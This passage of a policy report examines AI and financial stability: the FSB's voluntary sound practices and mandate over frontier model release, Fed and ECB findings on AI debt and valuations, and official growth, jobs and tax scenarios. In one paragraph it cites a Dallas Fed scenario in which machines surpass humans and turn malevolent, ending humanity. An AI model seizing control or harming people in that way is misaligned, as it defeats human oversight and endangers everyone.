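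The practices are not binding. According to HSF Kramer's *Fintech roundup* (2026), the FSB said in June that it did not intend them to be an international standard or to prescribe one approach, although it "strongly encourages" boards to consult them.

The twelve practices are voluntary, but they can still influence banks, because a bank will want a good answer if a supervisor asks how its controls compare with them. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will influence supervisors and advises firms to measure themselves against them. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, feared this influence. In its reply to the consultation, GFMA (2026) asked authorities not to turn the practices or the case studies published with them into prescriptive rules. It welcomed the FSB's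 point that avoiding AI also has risks. The final text keeps this point and gives the example of a firm that becomes worse at detecting cyberattacks.

Even if every bank followed all twelve practices, that would not achieve what Bailey asked for in August. Like the rules on banks' suppliers, the practices don't cover a model that only attackers use.

The practice on choosing a model could give developers a commercial reason to have their models independently tested, if large banks refused to buy any model without test results. But a developer could give up those customers and release the model to everyone else. Rules for developers would have to apply whether or not a bank is a customer, and since bank supervisors have no power over developers, an authority that does would have to enforce them.

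### What followed in October and November

The FSB published Bailey's next letter to the G20 on 12 October, three days before a meeting in Bangkok. In it, Bailey again named AI among the risks to the financial system, alongside volatile government bonds and private credit, according to the FSB's summary, reprinted by Basar (2026) in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*. The FSB said "safe adoption of AI across the financial system" would remain an important part of its 2027 agenda.

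In August, the FSB's summary of Bailey's letter put release and deployment near the top. In October, with the word "adoption", the summary returned to how banks use AI. Bailey may not have changed his mind, since the October letter introduced several finished reports and the one on AI was the Sound Practices. But he could have pressed the ministers again after Asheville, and nothing in the FSB's summary suggests that he did.

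There appear to be no reports that the G20 ministers discussed release protocols in Bangkok. The exercises that the G7's finance chiefs approved there the same day also deal with events after a model is released.

FSB members then met in Basel on 16 and 17 November to settle their priorities for 2027, which included AI and stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value), according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). The members were also worried about the debt that pays for AI investment. The latest publications on the FSB (2026) website that month included a review of Türkiye's rules for crypto-assets and a progress report on cross-border payments, but none covered how governments should handle the release of a frontier model.

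The FSB has work under way on frontier models. InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026) describes two subjects from the August letter: how financial firms can safely use these models for cyber defence, and how they can respond to and recover from severe disruption. Work on both would help with problems national authorities have already faced. For example, supervisors would not each have to work out what a developer may keep after its model has searched a bank's source code if they had common advice. But the FSB can do this work without taking a position on model release.

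### Does the FSB have the mandate and expertise?

In August, the FSB promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". It describes its job as coordinating national financial authorities and promoting "regulatory, supervisory, and other financial sector policies" in the interest of financial stability. This would cover the release of an AI model only if it includes risks that arise outside the financial sector but affect it.

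A broad reading of the FSB's mandate has a precedent. In 2015, the FSB set up a task force on the financial risks of climate change. Its recommendations, published in 2017, asked companies in every industry to disclose these risks. They were voluntary, but several countries later wrote them into law. The FSB had no more authority over oil companies than it has over Anthropic. However, the task force asked companies to publish information for investors, and did not suggest that anyone should decide whether a company could sell its product.

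The FSB's reach is another advantage. It is in regular contact with about 70 jurisdictions beyond its own members, and unlike the G7 it includes both the US and China, which together could cover most frontier releases. China's membership is an obstacle to sharing details of unpatched flaws, as some members found in the spring, but it helps in agreeing on a procedure that developers in both countries would follow.

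The Financial Stability Board's members also have information that AI testers such as AISI can't get from their tests, including how quickly banks can patch their systems. Suppose a developer plans to hold a model back for 30 days while banks patch. Supervisors may know that 60 of the 100 largest banks can finish in that time, and that 95 could finish in 45 days. Waiting another 15 days would then cut the number of these banks exposed at release from 40 to 5.

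FSB members could not implement a standard on model release the way they implement standards for banks. The FSB can send reviewers to check on progress, but a central bank asked about model releases would mostly tell them that another department was responsible.

The FSB would also have trouble judging whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, because it does not test frontier models. Anthropic agreed in May to brief it, but those briefings are voluntary. As Governor of the Bank of England, Bailey can ask AISI for help, but most other FSB members have no such institute to ask.

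Finance officials would also tend to judge a model by what it could do to banks. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons might look harmless to them. They might favour releasing a model early because banks wanted it for defence, even if it posed other serious risks.

These are strong reasons not to let the FSB decide on releases or write the technical tests. The FSB could still advise the people who do, and its members are the best available source on patching times and shared systems. Bailey's letter is compatible with this, since he asked governments to act on release and made only a modest promise on the FSB's behalf.

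In many countries, however, nobody in government is responsible for frontier model releases, so there is no one to receive the advice. The FSB could begin by asking each member which domestic authority would deal with a dangerous model, and whether its finance ministry or central bank has a contact there. It already uses similar surveys to find gaps in banking rules. If a member could not name an authority, its finance minister would have a specific gap to raise in cabinet.

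## The AI investment boom as a financial stability risk

Besides the risk of hacking with AI, Bailey's August letter to the G20 warned that high share prices, investors' borrowing and optimism about AI could together make a future market fall worse (Financial Stability Board, 2026). This danger comes from a drop in the value of AI companies rather than from what their models do, so even a harmless and useful model could contribute to a crash if it earned much less than investors had expected.

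People who work in financial markets increasingly share this worry. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports a survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ran for the Fed's November Financial Stability Report. Of 23 respondents, 87% named AI-related risks, up from 50% in the spring. A year earlier the figure was 30%, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). Fewer respondents named cyberattacks (43%), but that share had more than doubled since the spring. The rise in concern about AI is clear, although the sample is tiny (87% is 20 people) and "AI-related risks" is a broad category.

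### How losses could spread

A company's share price depends on the profits investors expect it to make. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year and investors value it at 40 times its profits, or $400 million. If they become less optimistic and value it at only 25 times its profits, it is worth $250 million, a fall of more than a third, even though its profits haven't changed. When a few such companies make up a large part of the market, savers who own shares across the whole market lose money too.

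Fed governor Michael Barr said in a speech on 16 November that an AI bust could slow the economy in two ways. Companies would cut their investment, which is part of GDP, and people who had lost wealth would spend less. He also warned about bank runs by AI agents. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) reproduces long passages of the speech.

Barr also discussed "circular financing". Chipmakers and hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres) have invested over $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups, which use the money to buy chips or rent computing power from the same investors. Suppose a chipmaker pays 10 for shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends the 10 on chips that cost 3 to make. The chipmaker reports sales of 10 and a profit of 7. If its shares trade at 30 times profits, the deal has added 210 to its market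 value. But its cash has fallen by 3, and in return it has only a stake in the developer. If the developer never finds enough paying customers, the stake becomes worthless, the sales stop, and the chipmaker loses the 210 in market value.

That is an extreme case, and careful investors would discount such sales. Barr said the investments make up a small share of the big companies' balance sheets but are critical for the smaller firms, which will eventually have to replace the money with revenue from customers.

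Debt is a separate problem because much of it pays for equipment that quickly wears out or becomes obsolete. Most of the cost of an AI data centre is specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). If a data centre company borrows 100, to be repaid in equal instalments over ten years, and spends it on chips that are obsolete after five, it will then still owe 50 and have almost nothing to sell. It can repay the rest if the chips earned enough while they were new, but otherwise the lender takes a loss.

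Lenders know this, so large technology companies often guarantee the resale value of the chips or the data centre. If a company guarantees that a batch of chips will fetch 40 after three years and they fetch only 15, it pays the missing 25. A rich company can afford one such payment. But a slump in demand lowers the price of everybody's chips, so many guarantees would come due at about the same time, as in the ten-bank problem, where the banks shared a supplier.

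The last part of the mechanism is leverage, or investing with borrowed money. Suppose a fund holds assets of 200 against debt of 100, so its own money (its equity) is 100. If prices fall by 20%, the assets are worth 160 and the debt is still 100, so equity drops to 60. The fund, or the bank lending to it, wants assets to be no more than twice equity, and that limit is now 120. The fund must therefore sell 40 of assets and repay debt with the cash.

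Other funds in the same position are selling too, which pushes prices down further. If prices fall another 5%, the fund's remaining 120 of assets becomes 114, its equity becomes 54, and it has to sell 6 more. The rounds of selling get smaller and soon stop in this example, but more leverage makes them much larger. A fund with the same 200 of assets but debt of 150 has equity of only 50, an assets-to-equity ratio of four to one, so a 25% fall would wipe it out. After a 20% fall, its equity is 10 and it must sell 120 to get back to four to one, three times as much as the first fund.

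The severity of a sell-off depends on who is willing to buy. Most policymakers at the Federal Reserve's meeting of 27 and 28 October pointed to hedge funds' leverage, or to dealers' limited capacity to handle trades under stress, as factors that could amplify a shock, according to *Federal Reserve policymakers concerned about financial system risks, minutes show*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

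### What the Federal Reserve found in November

The Fed published its Financial Stability Report on 13 November. It was the Fed's first separate assessment of how companies are paying for AI infrastructure, according to UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*, which relays a Fortune story. The assessment covers Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

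| | Fed figures, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Debt on the seven companies' balance sheets | Expected to pass $800 billion by the end of the year |
| Leases they have signed that have not yet started | About $1 trillion |
| Their guarantees and contract commitments | Over $2 trillion |
| Debt securities issued to pay for advanced computing, all borrowers | Over $680 billion by October, against $130 billion in all of 2023 |
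| Exposure of the largest US banks to technology firms, data centre developers, related financing vehicles and utilities | About $1 trillion |

The second and third rows are the source of the headline figure of $3 trillion in commitments that don't count as debt, which appears in Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, and elsewhere. The figure is a maximum, because a guarantee costs nothing if the chips keep their value. It is also undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2040 counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. A lease at $10 billion a year for 15 years adds $150 billion to the total, but at an interest rate of 5% it is worth about $104 billion today. The company also gets the use of a building in return for its rent.

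Barr was more worried about opacity. Many of the commitments support projects by firms with weaker credit, and the riskier part of the resulting debt may end up with insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders. If investors can't tell who is exposed, they may sell anything that might be exposed.

At the Fed's October 2025 meeting, several policymakers already thought a "disorderly fall in equity prices" was possible if investors abruptly changed their minds about AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Fed Minutes Show 'Many' Officials Lean Against December Cut* (2025). Their concern about debt grew later, according to Exame's *Fed endurece tom sobre impacto da IA na estabilidade financeira dos EUA* (2026), which compares the minutes of successive meetings. In January 2026 only a few policymakers thought AI financing in opaque private markets needed watching, and Fed staff thought most technology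 companies had so little debt that they could take on more. By October most policymakers said that AI-related debt had grown quickly, much of it through complex and opaque structures, and almost all discussed what would happen if the returns disappointed investors.

Overall, though, the staff thought the financial system's weaknesses could amplify a shock only "somewhat more than usual", and that strong bank and household finances would protect the system from worse.

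### The European Central Bank's review

The ECB published its Financial Stability Review on 18 November. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB warned that financing worries or cheaper AI models could undermine the "ambitious earnings expectations" behind share prices, and that losses could spread from shares to bonds.

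A year earlier, the ECB's vice-president at the time, Luis de Guindos, had said companies' healthier finances meant that the boom was not directly comparable with the internet-share bubble of the 1990s (Malay Mail's *ECB warns stretched AI valuations, soaring sovereign debt threaten stability* (2025)). In 2026 the ECB did draw parallels, both with that bubble and with the American mortgage boom of the early 2000s, although it stopped short of calling AI a bubble. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish account, gives the figures behind the change:

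- Most hyperscalers now have negative free cash flow, which means that their investment exceeds the cash their business brings in.
- They have issued over $200 billion of bonds this year in the US market alone.
- Technology giants' commitments outside the balance sheet came to over $4 trillion at the end of June.
- American companies going public for the first time are on course to raise about $212 billion in 2026, compared with about $44 billion in 2025.

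The ECB's $4 trillion and the Fed's $3 trillion don't necessarily conflict, since the two institutions may have counted different companies or contracts.

European investors have lent directly to the hyperscalers, which account for almost 8% of euro bonds with a good credit rating and more than ten years left to run. Investors have also begun to charge these companies more than others with the same rating, and the ECB thought this might mean that investors find the ratings too generous. Governments also borrow in bond markets, and the Council on Foreign Relations' August podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* links AI borrowing to higher yields on US government bonds. Inflation and budget deficits also raise yields, so it is hard to say how much AI adds. But finance ministries would notice even a small effect, because an extra 0.1 percentage points on $2 trillion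 of new bonds costs $2 billion a year.

The ECB considered euro-area banks well placed, with bad loans at a record low of 2.2% in September. It was more worried about investment funds and hedge funds. US technology and AI companies make up 16% to 26% of the shares that non-bank investors hold, depending on the type of investor. If those companies' shares fell by 30% and other share prices stayed the same, these investors would lose about 5% to 8% of the value of their shares. A pension saver could absorb that loss, but it might be too much for a fund with a lot of debt or one whose customers can all withdraw their money on the same day.

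A smaller fall had already happened. By 2 November the Nasdaq, a US share index dominated by technology companies, was nearly 8% below its peak after results from Alphabet, Intel, Amazon and others, according to The Standard's *ECB flags AI valuations, bond stress and fund losses as main risks* (2026). "Obviously, everybody's exposed to that," said Vujčić of the ECB. Two weeks later, the ECB still described government bond markets as orderly.

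### How large would the losses be?

Officials have described how losses would spread in more detail than they have said how large the losses would be.

| Institution | Scenario | Result or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | Simulated "severe shock" to global private credit, with a sell-off in shares and risky bonds | "Limited" direct losses for euro-area institutions; larger knock-on losses, particularly for insurers and pension funds |
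| Federal Reserve | Returns on AI investment disappoint investors | Weaknesses could amplify shocks "somewhat more than usual" |
| IMF | The AI boom turns into a bust | "Low probability, very high impact" |
| FSB | A market correction, with investors heavily in debt | High valuations and AI optimism could amplify it |

The ECB's entry, described in the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*, is the only simulation in the table. Private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, finances some data centres. The ECB found that Europeans would lose little in the first round, on the loans themselves, but more in the second, as the prices of shares and risky company loans fell everywhere. The fund example follows the same pattern, with forced sales coming after the original loss.

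The IMF's judgement comes from Georgieva's remarks in Brussels in June, as reported by The Next Web. She did not quantify the impact. The IMF's October stability report also listed a correction in AI investment among the main threats to markets. The FSB's judgement comes from Bailey's August letter. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had warned about AI-related bets in July, in the same report that discussed cyberattacks.

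A supervisor can't work out how much capital a bank should hold from the phrase "low probability, very high impact", because it gives no figure for the loss. A 5% chance of losing $10 trillion and a 20% chance of losing $2.5 trillion have the same expected loss, $500 billion, but a bank needs far more capital to survive the first.

Central bankers have also begun to think about what they would do in a crash. At the Fed's October meeting, a few policymakers raised the idea of requiring banks to hold more capital, and a few considered a dedicated way for the Fed to buy assets to protect financial stability. Some wanted banks to be readier to use the Fed's emergency loans. Cutting interest rates, the usual response to a slump, would be awkward because inflation was high and almost all the policymakers expected to raise rates further. Several also thought interest rates were the wrong tool for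 market turmoil, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

The Fed might stop a fire sale by buying assets, but investors who expect it to step in have less reason to limit their borrowing now. The Fed has also had trouble keeping such a programme narrow. The bond purchases it began in March 2020 to calm markets turned into a general stimulus.

### The case that the boom is sound

Optimists argue that the companies doing most of the spending are very profitable and pay for it mainly from those profits, and that demand for AI is real. The figures support this better for the largest companies than for the rest.

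The Next Web put big technology companies' AI-related spending for 2026 at over $700 billion. Outside money covers about 40% of that, counting the ECB's figure of $200 billion for US bonds and the $85 billion that Alphabet raised by selling shares. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover slightly different companies and leave out leases and bonds sold elsewhere, but it suggests that the largest companies were paying for more than half of the investment themselves. They raised the rest mostly by borrowing, which is why free cash flow could turn negative at companies with large profits.

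By October, the Fed had counted $680 billion of debt securities across the whole industry, almost as much as the big companies' entire spending for the year. Much of this debt must come from other borrowers, such as data centre developers, which can't use profits from a search engine or an online shop to cover a bad year. Barr said that weaker firms' cost of capital had risen significantly in recent months.

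The evidence on revenue is also mixed. Nvidia's November results beat analysts' forecasts, which shows that companies are still buying chips but not that they are earning enough from them. Some of these companies are spending money that came from their suppliers.

Barr shared part of the optimists' view. Because the debt behind the boom was "still-limited", he worried less about direct losses than about hedge funds selling in a hurry. He also said there might be no downturn, and that demand might use all the capacity now under construction "and then some" (Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*).

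He compared the boom with telecoms companies' investment in the late 1990s. The hyperscalers' spending and borrowing since 2020 had not yet passed the telecoms companies' totals from 1995 onwards, but he thought they might soon. Demand for the extra fibre-optic cable from that boom took years to arrive in some places. Many AI investors could therefore lose money even if the optimists are right about the technology, especially since chips age much faster than cable.

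### Would a pause in AI development hurt markets?

The second framing could work against safety. If pension funds, banks and tax revenues all depend on AI companies doing well, a government has a reason not to restrict them. Mint's account of the Fed's report and The Brussels Times' account of the ECB's include several possible triggers for a fall, such as disappointing earnings, slower adoption, financing worries and cheaper rivals. Neither account mentions a pause in training, a shelved release or a serious incident, though any of these could also trigger one.

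A hypothetical developer earns 50 this year and expects to earn 80 next year, thanks to a new model. It has already committed to spending 70 next year on computing power and other costs. If it shelves the model for a year, it earns 50 again and must borrow the missing 20 from investors who have just had bad news. If it can't borrow the money, its cloud supplier doesn't get paid, and the supplier's lenders start to worry. If it had committed to costs of only 45, it would have lost most of its expected profit to the same delay but could still have paid its bills.

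The two framings therefore support some of the same policies. Debt and long fixed contracts make a pause expensive, so officials who discourage them now, for purely financial reasons, also make it easier to restrict a dangerous model later. Acting early matters because, once the contracts are signed, a developer can argue that a restriction would endanger the financial system.

The effect would also depend on which activity stopped. A developer that pauses training can still sell its existing models. A hyperscaler that delays buying chips improves its cash flow, but the chipmaker loses sales. An order to withdraw a model from sale is harsher. The US order in June led Anthropic to cut off every customer from its two newest models. Anthropic was still private at the time, so it had no daily share price to fall. It was due to start trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after which a similar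 order would cost ordinary shareholders money within minutes.

An official who cared only about markets might still want to pause AI development. Suppose a pause would certainly cost AI investors 5 units, and without a pause there is a 10% chance of an incident that costs them 80. The expected loss without a pause is 8, so the official would choose to pause. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is 4 and the official would let development continue, even if the incident would also do great harm to people who own no shares. Officials who used a purely financial test would therefore approve too few pauses.

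A government trying to protect share prices would be biased towards established companies more than against regulation as such, so it would not always favour lighter rules. The ECB named cheaper AI models among the threats to those prices, so such a government might welcome restrictions on open-weight models. Some safety researchers might support the same restrictions for different reasons.

Officials' behaviour so far doesn't show that financial exposure has made them lenient. The US imposed its June order in the middle of the boom. In September Bessent urged Congress to keep developers liable for the harm their models cause, which would lower the companies' value if it had any effect. Bailey warned about AI share prices and called for safe release in the same letter.

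The temptation is probably weaker at central banks, which have no say over releases in any case. Barr stressed that Fed policymakers "do not target levels of financial markets". Finance ministers are more exposed because they answer to voters with pensions and count on taxes from profits and share sales. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the Fed's October minutes also say that AI investment now drives so much of US economic growth that a crisis could be harder to manage. As more growth comes from building data centres, ministers have more to lose by slowing the companies that use them.

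## Growth, jobs and extreme scenarios in economic officials' planning

Governments tolerate the risks of the AI boom partly because they expect it to make their economies grow faster. Most official estimates put the gain at only a few tenths of a percentage point a year. A few central bankers and their staff have also described futures in which AI replaces most workers or kills everyone, but they have given few numbers. The most detailed official work on a large change concerns British tax revenue and spreads the change over 45 years.

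### From a small productivity gain to human extinction

In June 2025 Wynne and Derr, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charted four possible paths for US GDP per person up to 2050 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. One continues the growth trend since 1870, about 1.9% a year, and another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. The other two show a "technological singularity", in which machines surpass human intelligence and either learn to produce everything, which ends scarcity, or turn malevolent, and humanity dies out.

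Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for either extreme and thought the extra 0.3 points of annual growth was more reasonable. After ten years, that would leave income per person about 3% above the trend, which they called "not trivial but not earth shattering". But 0.3 points was the lowest estimate in a range from Goldman Sachs. Over the same period, the bank's median estimate of 1.5 points would leave income about 16% above the trend, and its highest estimate of 3 points would leave it about 34% above.

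In the Financial Times column *Who's right about AI*, Thornhill remarked on how rarely a central bank models human extinction. "Models" overstates what the Dallas Fed article does, since its two extreme scenarios are hypothetical and have no probabilities attached. The article also includes a disclaimer that its views are not those of the Dallas Fed.

Michael Barr, a more senior official who was then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also gave his personal views when he described two AI scenarios in February 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (Barr, 2025) contrasts steady productivity gains with a transformation in which AI directs scientific research and cures diseases that doctors had considered incurable. Barr warned that the second scenario could concentrate economic and political power in very few hands, and he wanted agreed red lines and safeguards against misuse.

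In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) set out three scenarios, none of which includes a loss of control. AI might spread gradually enough for most workers to adapt. It might spread so fast that it causes a "jobless boom", in which layoffs soar and a large share of people can't find work at all. Or progress might stall for lack of data, electricity or capital, in which case the main danger would shift from jobs to the financial system. Barr thought the evidence so far fitted gradual adoption best.

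The IMF's magazine had published a more radical set of scenarios in December 2023. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023), a guest author from the University of Virginia, considered business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years, and AGI within five. He defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and gave each scenario a probability of more than 10%. *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides from October 2024 hosted by the Joint Vienna Institute (JVI), which trains public officials, shortened the fastest path to three to five years.

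In Korinek's model, wages rise at first in all three scenarios, but collapse as the economy gets close to AGI. For example, if a job has ten tasks and machines do nine of them cheaply, the worker can spend all day on the tenth, produce far more and earn more. Once a machine can do the tenth task for $2 an hour, nobody will pay a person $40 an hour to do it. Output then grows quickly because a shortage of workers no longer limits it.

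Korinek asked governments to test their tax systems, welfare programmes and financial rules against each scenario. The official body that has come closest to doing this is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which examines the UK's public finances independently of the Treasury. Its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (July 2026) gives a central estimate that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. It also includes a scenario in which wages' share of the economy halves.

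| Exercise | Standing | Most extreme outcome | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek, December 2023 | Guest article in the IMF's magazine | AGI within five years; wages collapse | Each scenario more than 10% likely |
| Wynne and Derr, June 2025 | Staff article at the Dallas Fed | Human extinction | Extra growth of 0.3 points a year for ten years in the preferred scenario |
| Barr, February 2026 | Personal views of a Fed governor | "Jobless boom" | Cites a study that puts the gain at 0.3 to 0.9 points a year |
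| OBR, July 2026 | Official position of the OBR | Wages fall from 40% to 20% of GDP by 2075–76 | AI adds 0.2 points a year, with alternatives from under 0.1 to 0.8 |

### How AI can raise inflation before it lowers it

The G20 statement of September 2026 commits central banks to try to "rigorously distinguish gains in productive capacity from changes in demand" as AI reshapes their economies. A central bank can let an economy grow when it is growing because it can produce more, but if growth comes only from people and companies spending more, prices will rise and the bank will probably have to raise interest rates.

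An AI boom raises demand before it raises the economy's capacity to produce. Suppose an economy can produce 100 a year and total spending is 100. Technology companies then start to spend an extra 2 a year on data centres. The builders need electricians, power and memory chips at once, but the finished computers don't raise output until other firms have learned to use them, say three years later. Until then, spending of 102 exceeds output of 100, and prices rise. In the fourth year, capacity rises to 104. If spending is still 102, the pressure on prices is then downward.

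GDP figures don't show which of the two is happening, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if no one finds a good use for it.

In a speech in May, Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compared AI to a "news shock", in which the promise of more supply later raises demand now (Musalem, 2026, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*). Rising AI share prices add to demand because shareholders feel richer and spend more. He already saw the higher demand in the data, but not the extra supply. His staff put the probability that the US was in a period of high productivity growth at only 25% in the first quarter of 2026. Growth in output per hour had slowed to 0.8% that quarter, from 1.6% the quarter before.

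A central bank can cause inflation by overestimating how much AI has raised growth in the economy's capacity. Suppose that capacity grows by 2% a year, but the central bank believes AI has raised this to 3% and lets spending grow at that rate. After three years, spending exceeds capacity by about 3%, and inflation is rising. Musalem says the Fed similarly overestimated productivity growth in the 1970s. Getting inflation down took a severe recession, and interest rates stayed high long afterwards because the public no longer trusted the Fed.

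If capacity does grow by 3% a year but the central bank holds spending growth to 2%, after three years the economy produces about 3% less than it could. In a $30 trillion economy, that is around $900 billion a year, and some people are unnecessarily out of work. Musalem would rather risk this mistake, since the Fed can cut rates once the productivity gains are clear. That is sensible when inflation is already above target, as it was when he spoke. But a rate cut doesn't undo all the damage. Barr cites research finding that people who start their careers in a weak job market can earn less for years afterwards.

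Optimists point to the 1990s, when the Fed under Alan Greenspan recognised that computers were raising productivity and didn't raise rates even though growth looked too fast. Musalem replies that the productivity gains didn't lead the Fed to cut rates either. It kept its rate above 5% while underlying inflation fell from about 3% towards 2%. Expanding trade, improving government budgets and cheap commodities also helped the Fed then. Those conditions are now absent or reversing.

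Some economists argue that lower interest rates would eventually offset any inflation they cause, because they would encourage investment in AI, which would raise supply. Investment does respond to borrowing costs. But if investors conclude that the central bank is no longer committed to controlling inflation, they will charge more for long-term loans, making data centres that take years to pay off more expensive to finance.

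Even if AI succeeds, interest rates may have to be higher. When people expect many years of fast growth, households borrow against their future pay and companies borrow to invest. This borrowing raises the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Barr had already modestly raised his estimate of the neutral rate and thought the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for lower rates.

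The jobless boom could have the opposite effect. Musalem notes that the neutral rate could fall if AI displaces workers and increases inequality. A central bank might therefore need higher rates if AI makes most workers richer and lower rates if it makes them redundant. But lower rates wouldn't bring back jobs that machines do for less. Barr says dealing with such lasting unemployment would require policies that central banks don't control.

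The G20's sentence sets an aim but gives no method. Korinek suggested that officials track AI test results, investment, adoption by firms, and productivity and employment statistics. Investment is an awkward measure for a central bank because a big increase is both a sign of future capacity and a source of inflation today. *Productivity and Employment*, Money and Banking's August commentary, examines, among other questions, how far the Fed can still trust its usual guides.

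### Young workers and the G7's surveys

So far, AI has had little visible effect on total employment. In May, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly said she saw no evidence that AI would cause mass unemployment but did see some early "green shoots" in productivity, according to investingLive's *I don't see mass unemployment or displacement from AI* (2026).

The evidence on young workers is more worrying. Barr cited a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that used payroll records to follow workers in exposed jobs such as software development and customer service. Employment of early-career workers in those jobs fell relative to that of experienced colleagues and of young people in less exposed jobs. In an August 2026 update, the three economists estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

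These results are compatible. If young people in the most exposed jobs were 1% of all workers, a 19% fall in their employment would lower total employment by only 0.19%, which is easy to miss in national statistics. Companies also find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. In a New York Fed survey that Barr cites, some firms using AI had reduced their hiring plans and made a few layoffs, but many more planned to retrain their existing staff, which doesn't help people looking for a first job.

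It is still hard to say how much of the gap AI caused. Comparing young people in jobs more and less exposed to AI helps to rule out a general slump as the cause, but not a slump in software hiring that happened to hit beginners hardest.

In March, the OBR also judged that the effect of AI on the British job market was not yet clear. It wrote that the market's weakness came from new entrants "struggling to find work amid subdued hiring demand", as quoted by FE News. It judged that the recent rise in unemployment was probably cyclical, meaning it should fade as the economy recovers. New entrants are also the people AI would be expected to hurt first. Lower interest rates would help them if the OBR is right, but if the cause is AI, lower rates would help less and might mainly add to inflation.

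The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors hope to learn more from business surveys. A working group of G7 central banks has been asking companies how AI is spreading, and its findings may appear in the AI dashboard due in November 2026.

The results will depend heavily on whom the surveys ask and what they ask. In December 2025, 17% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI, but 88% of respondents in a McKinsey survey said their companies did. The Census Bureau surveys mostly small firms, while McKinsey surveys mostly large ones. If one G7 country's figure came from a survey like the Census Bureau's and another's from one like McKinsey's, the dashboard would show a large gap in adoption that might not exist.

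A survey that counts every firm equally can also hide the effect on workers. Suppose 90 firms with 10 employees each expect no change, and 10 firms with 1,000 employees each expect to cut half their staff. Only 10% of firms expect cuts, but those cuts would eliminate 5,000 of the 10,900 jobs, or 46%. And no survey can reach companies that don't exist yet, which may provide many of the new jobs.

### What falling wages would do to tax revenue

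Finance ministries have a direct interest in whether income from AI goes to wages or profits, because most of them tax wages more heavily. In the UK, the OBR calculates that over the long run the government would collect an average of 46% of wages and salaries in tax, compared with 27% of profits. Each pound that shifts from pay to profits would therefore reduce tax revenue by an average of 19 pence.

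The OBR's scenario applies this to the whole economy. Wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 20% in 2075–76, and profits rise by the same amount. The government loses tax revenue equal to 19% of the income that shifts, or 3.8% of GDP, so total tax falls from 38% of GDP to just over 34%. In an economy of £3 trillion, roughly the size of the UK's today, the loss would be £114 billion a year.

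The OBR considers this an illustration near the upper end of what economists have studied, and its main projection keeps the wage share constant. Labour's share of income, a broader measure, has stayed at about 55% of GDP since the mid-1980s, despite the spread of computers. Whether AI changes that depends on how often it replaces workers, how often it makes them more productive, and how many new jobs it creates. The OBR estimates that over the next ten years AI could replace the work of around 10% of the labour force and assist another 30%.

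The scenario is pessimistic in assuming that GDP is the same as in the main projection. If AI also made the economy 11% larger by 2075–76, the lower tax share would raise as much money as in that projection. This would take about 0.23 percentage points of extra growth a year for 45 years, on top of the AI gains the OBR already includes in its main projection. OBR (2026) concludes that higher productivity growth could help the public finances. But government spending tends to grow with the economy, and the government would also have to spend more on unemployment if millions of people lost their jobs.

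The scenario is mild in another respect, because the loss builds slowly. It reaches 3.8% of GDP over 45 years, or less than 0.1% a year, which a finance ministry could offset with small tax rises. If wages fell as far in ten years, the loss would grow by almost 0.4% of GDP, or about £11 billion, every year.

### Taxing and sharing the gains

The simplest response is to tax profits more. If the government taxed the extra profits in the OBR's scenario at 46% instead of 27%, it would recover all the lost revenue. But companies can move profits more easily than people can move jobs. The OBR warns that the gains from AI may end up abroad or in parts of the economy that are hard to tax. If a British insurer replaced its claims staff with an American company's model, much of what it used to pay in wages could become profit in the United States.

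The OBR notes that some commentators suggest taxing consumption or wealth instead. A consumption tax such as VAT falls on what people buy in Britain, wherever the seller keeps its profits. But the OBR expects VAT to raise about 7.5% of GDP by 2075–76, so covering the gap with VAT alone would require raising the standard rate from 20% to about 30%, even if people bought as much as before. People who had lost their wages to AI would pay more for most of what they bought. A wealth tax would not fall on them, but it would need regular valuations of assets whose prices can change quickly, and a British one would miss many of the American shareholders who own the AI companies.

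A tax on the use of AI would target the cause more directly, but it would be hard to design well, since a hospital that uses a model to help its doctors would pay the same way as a company that uses one to replace its staff. If AI raises wages more often than it destroys jobs, the tax would slow the gains it was meant to share.

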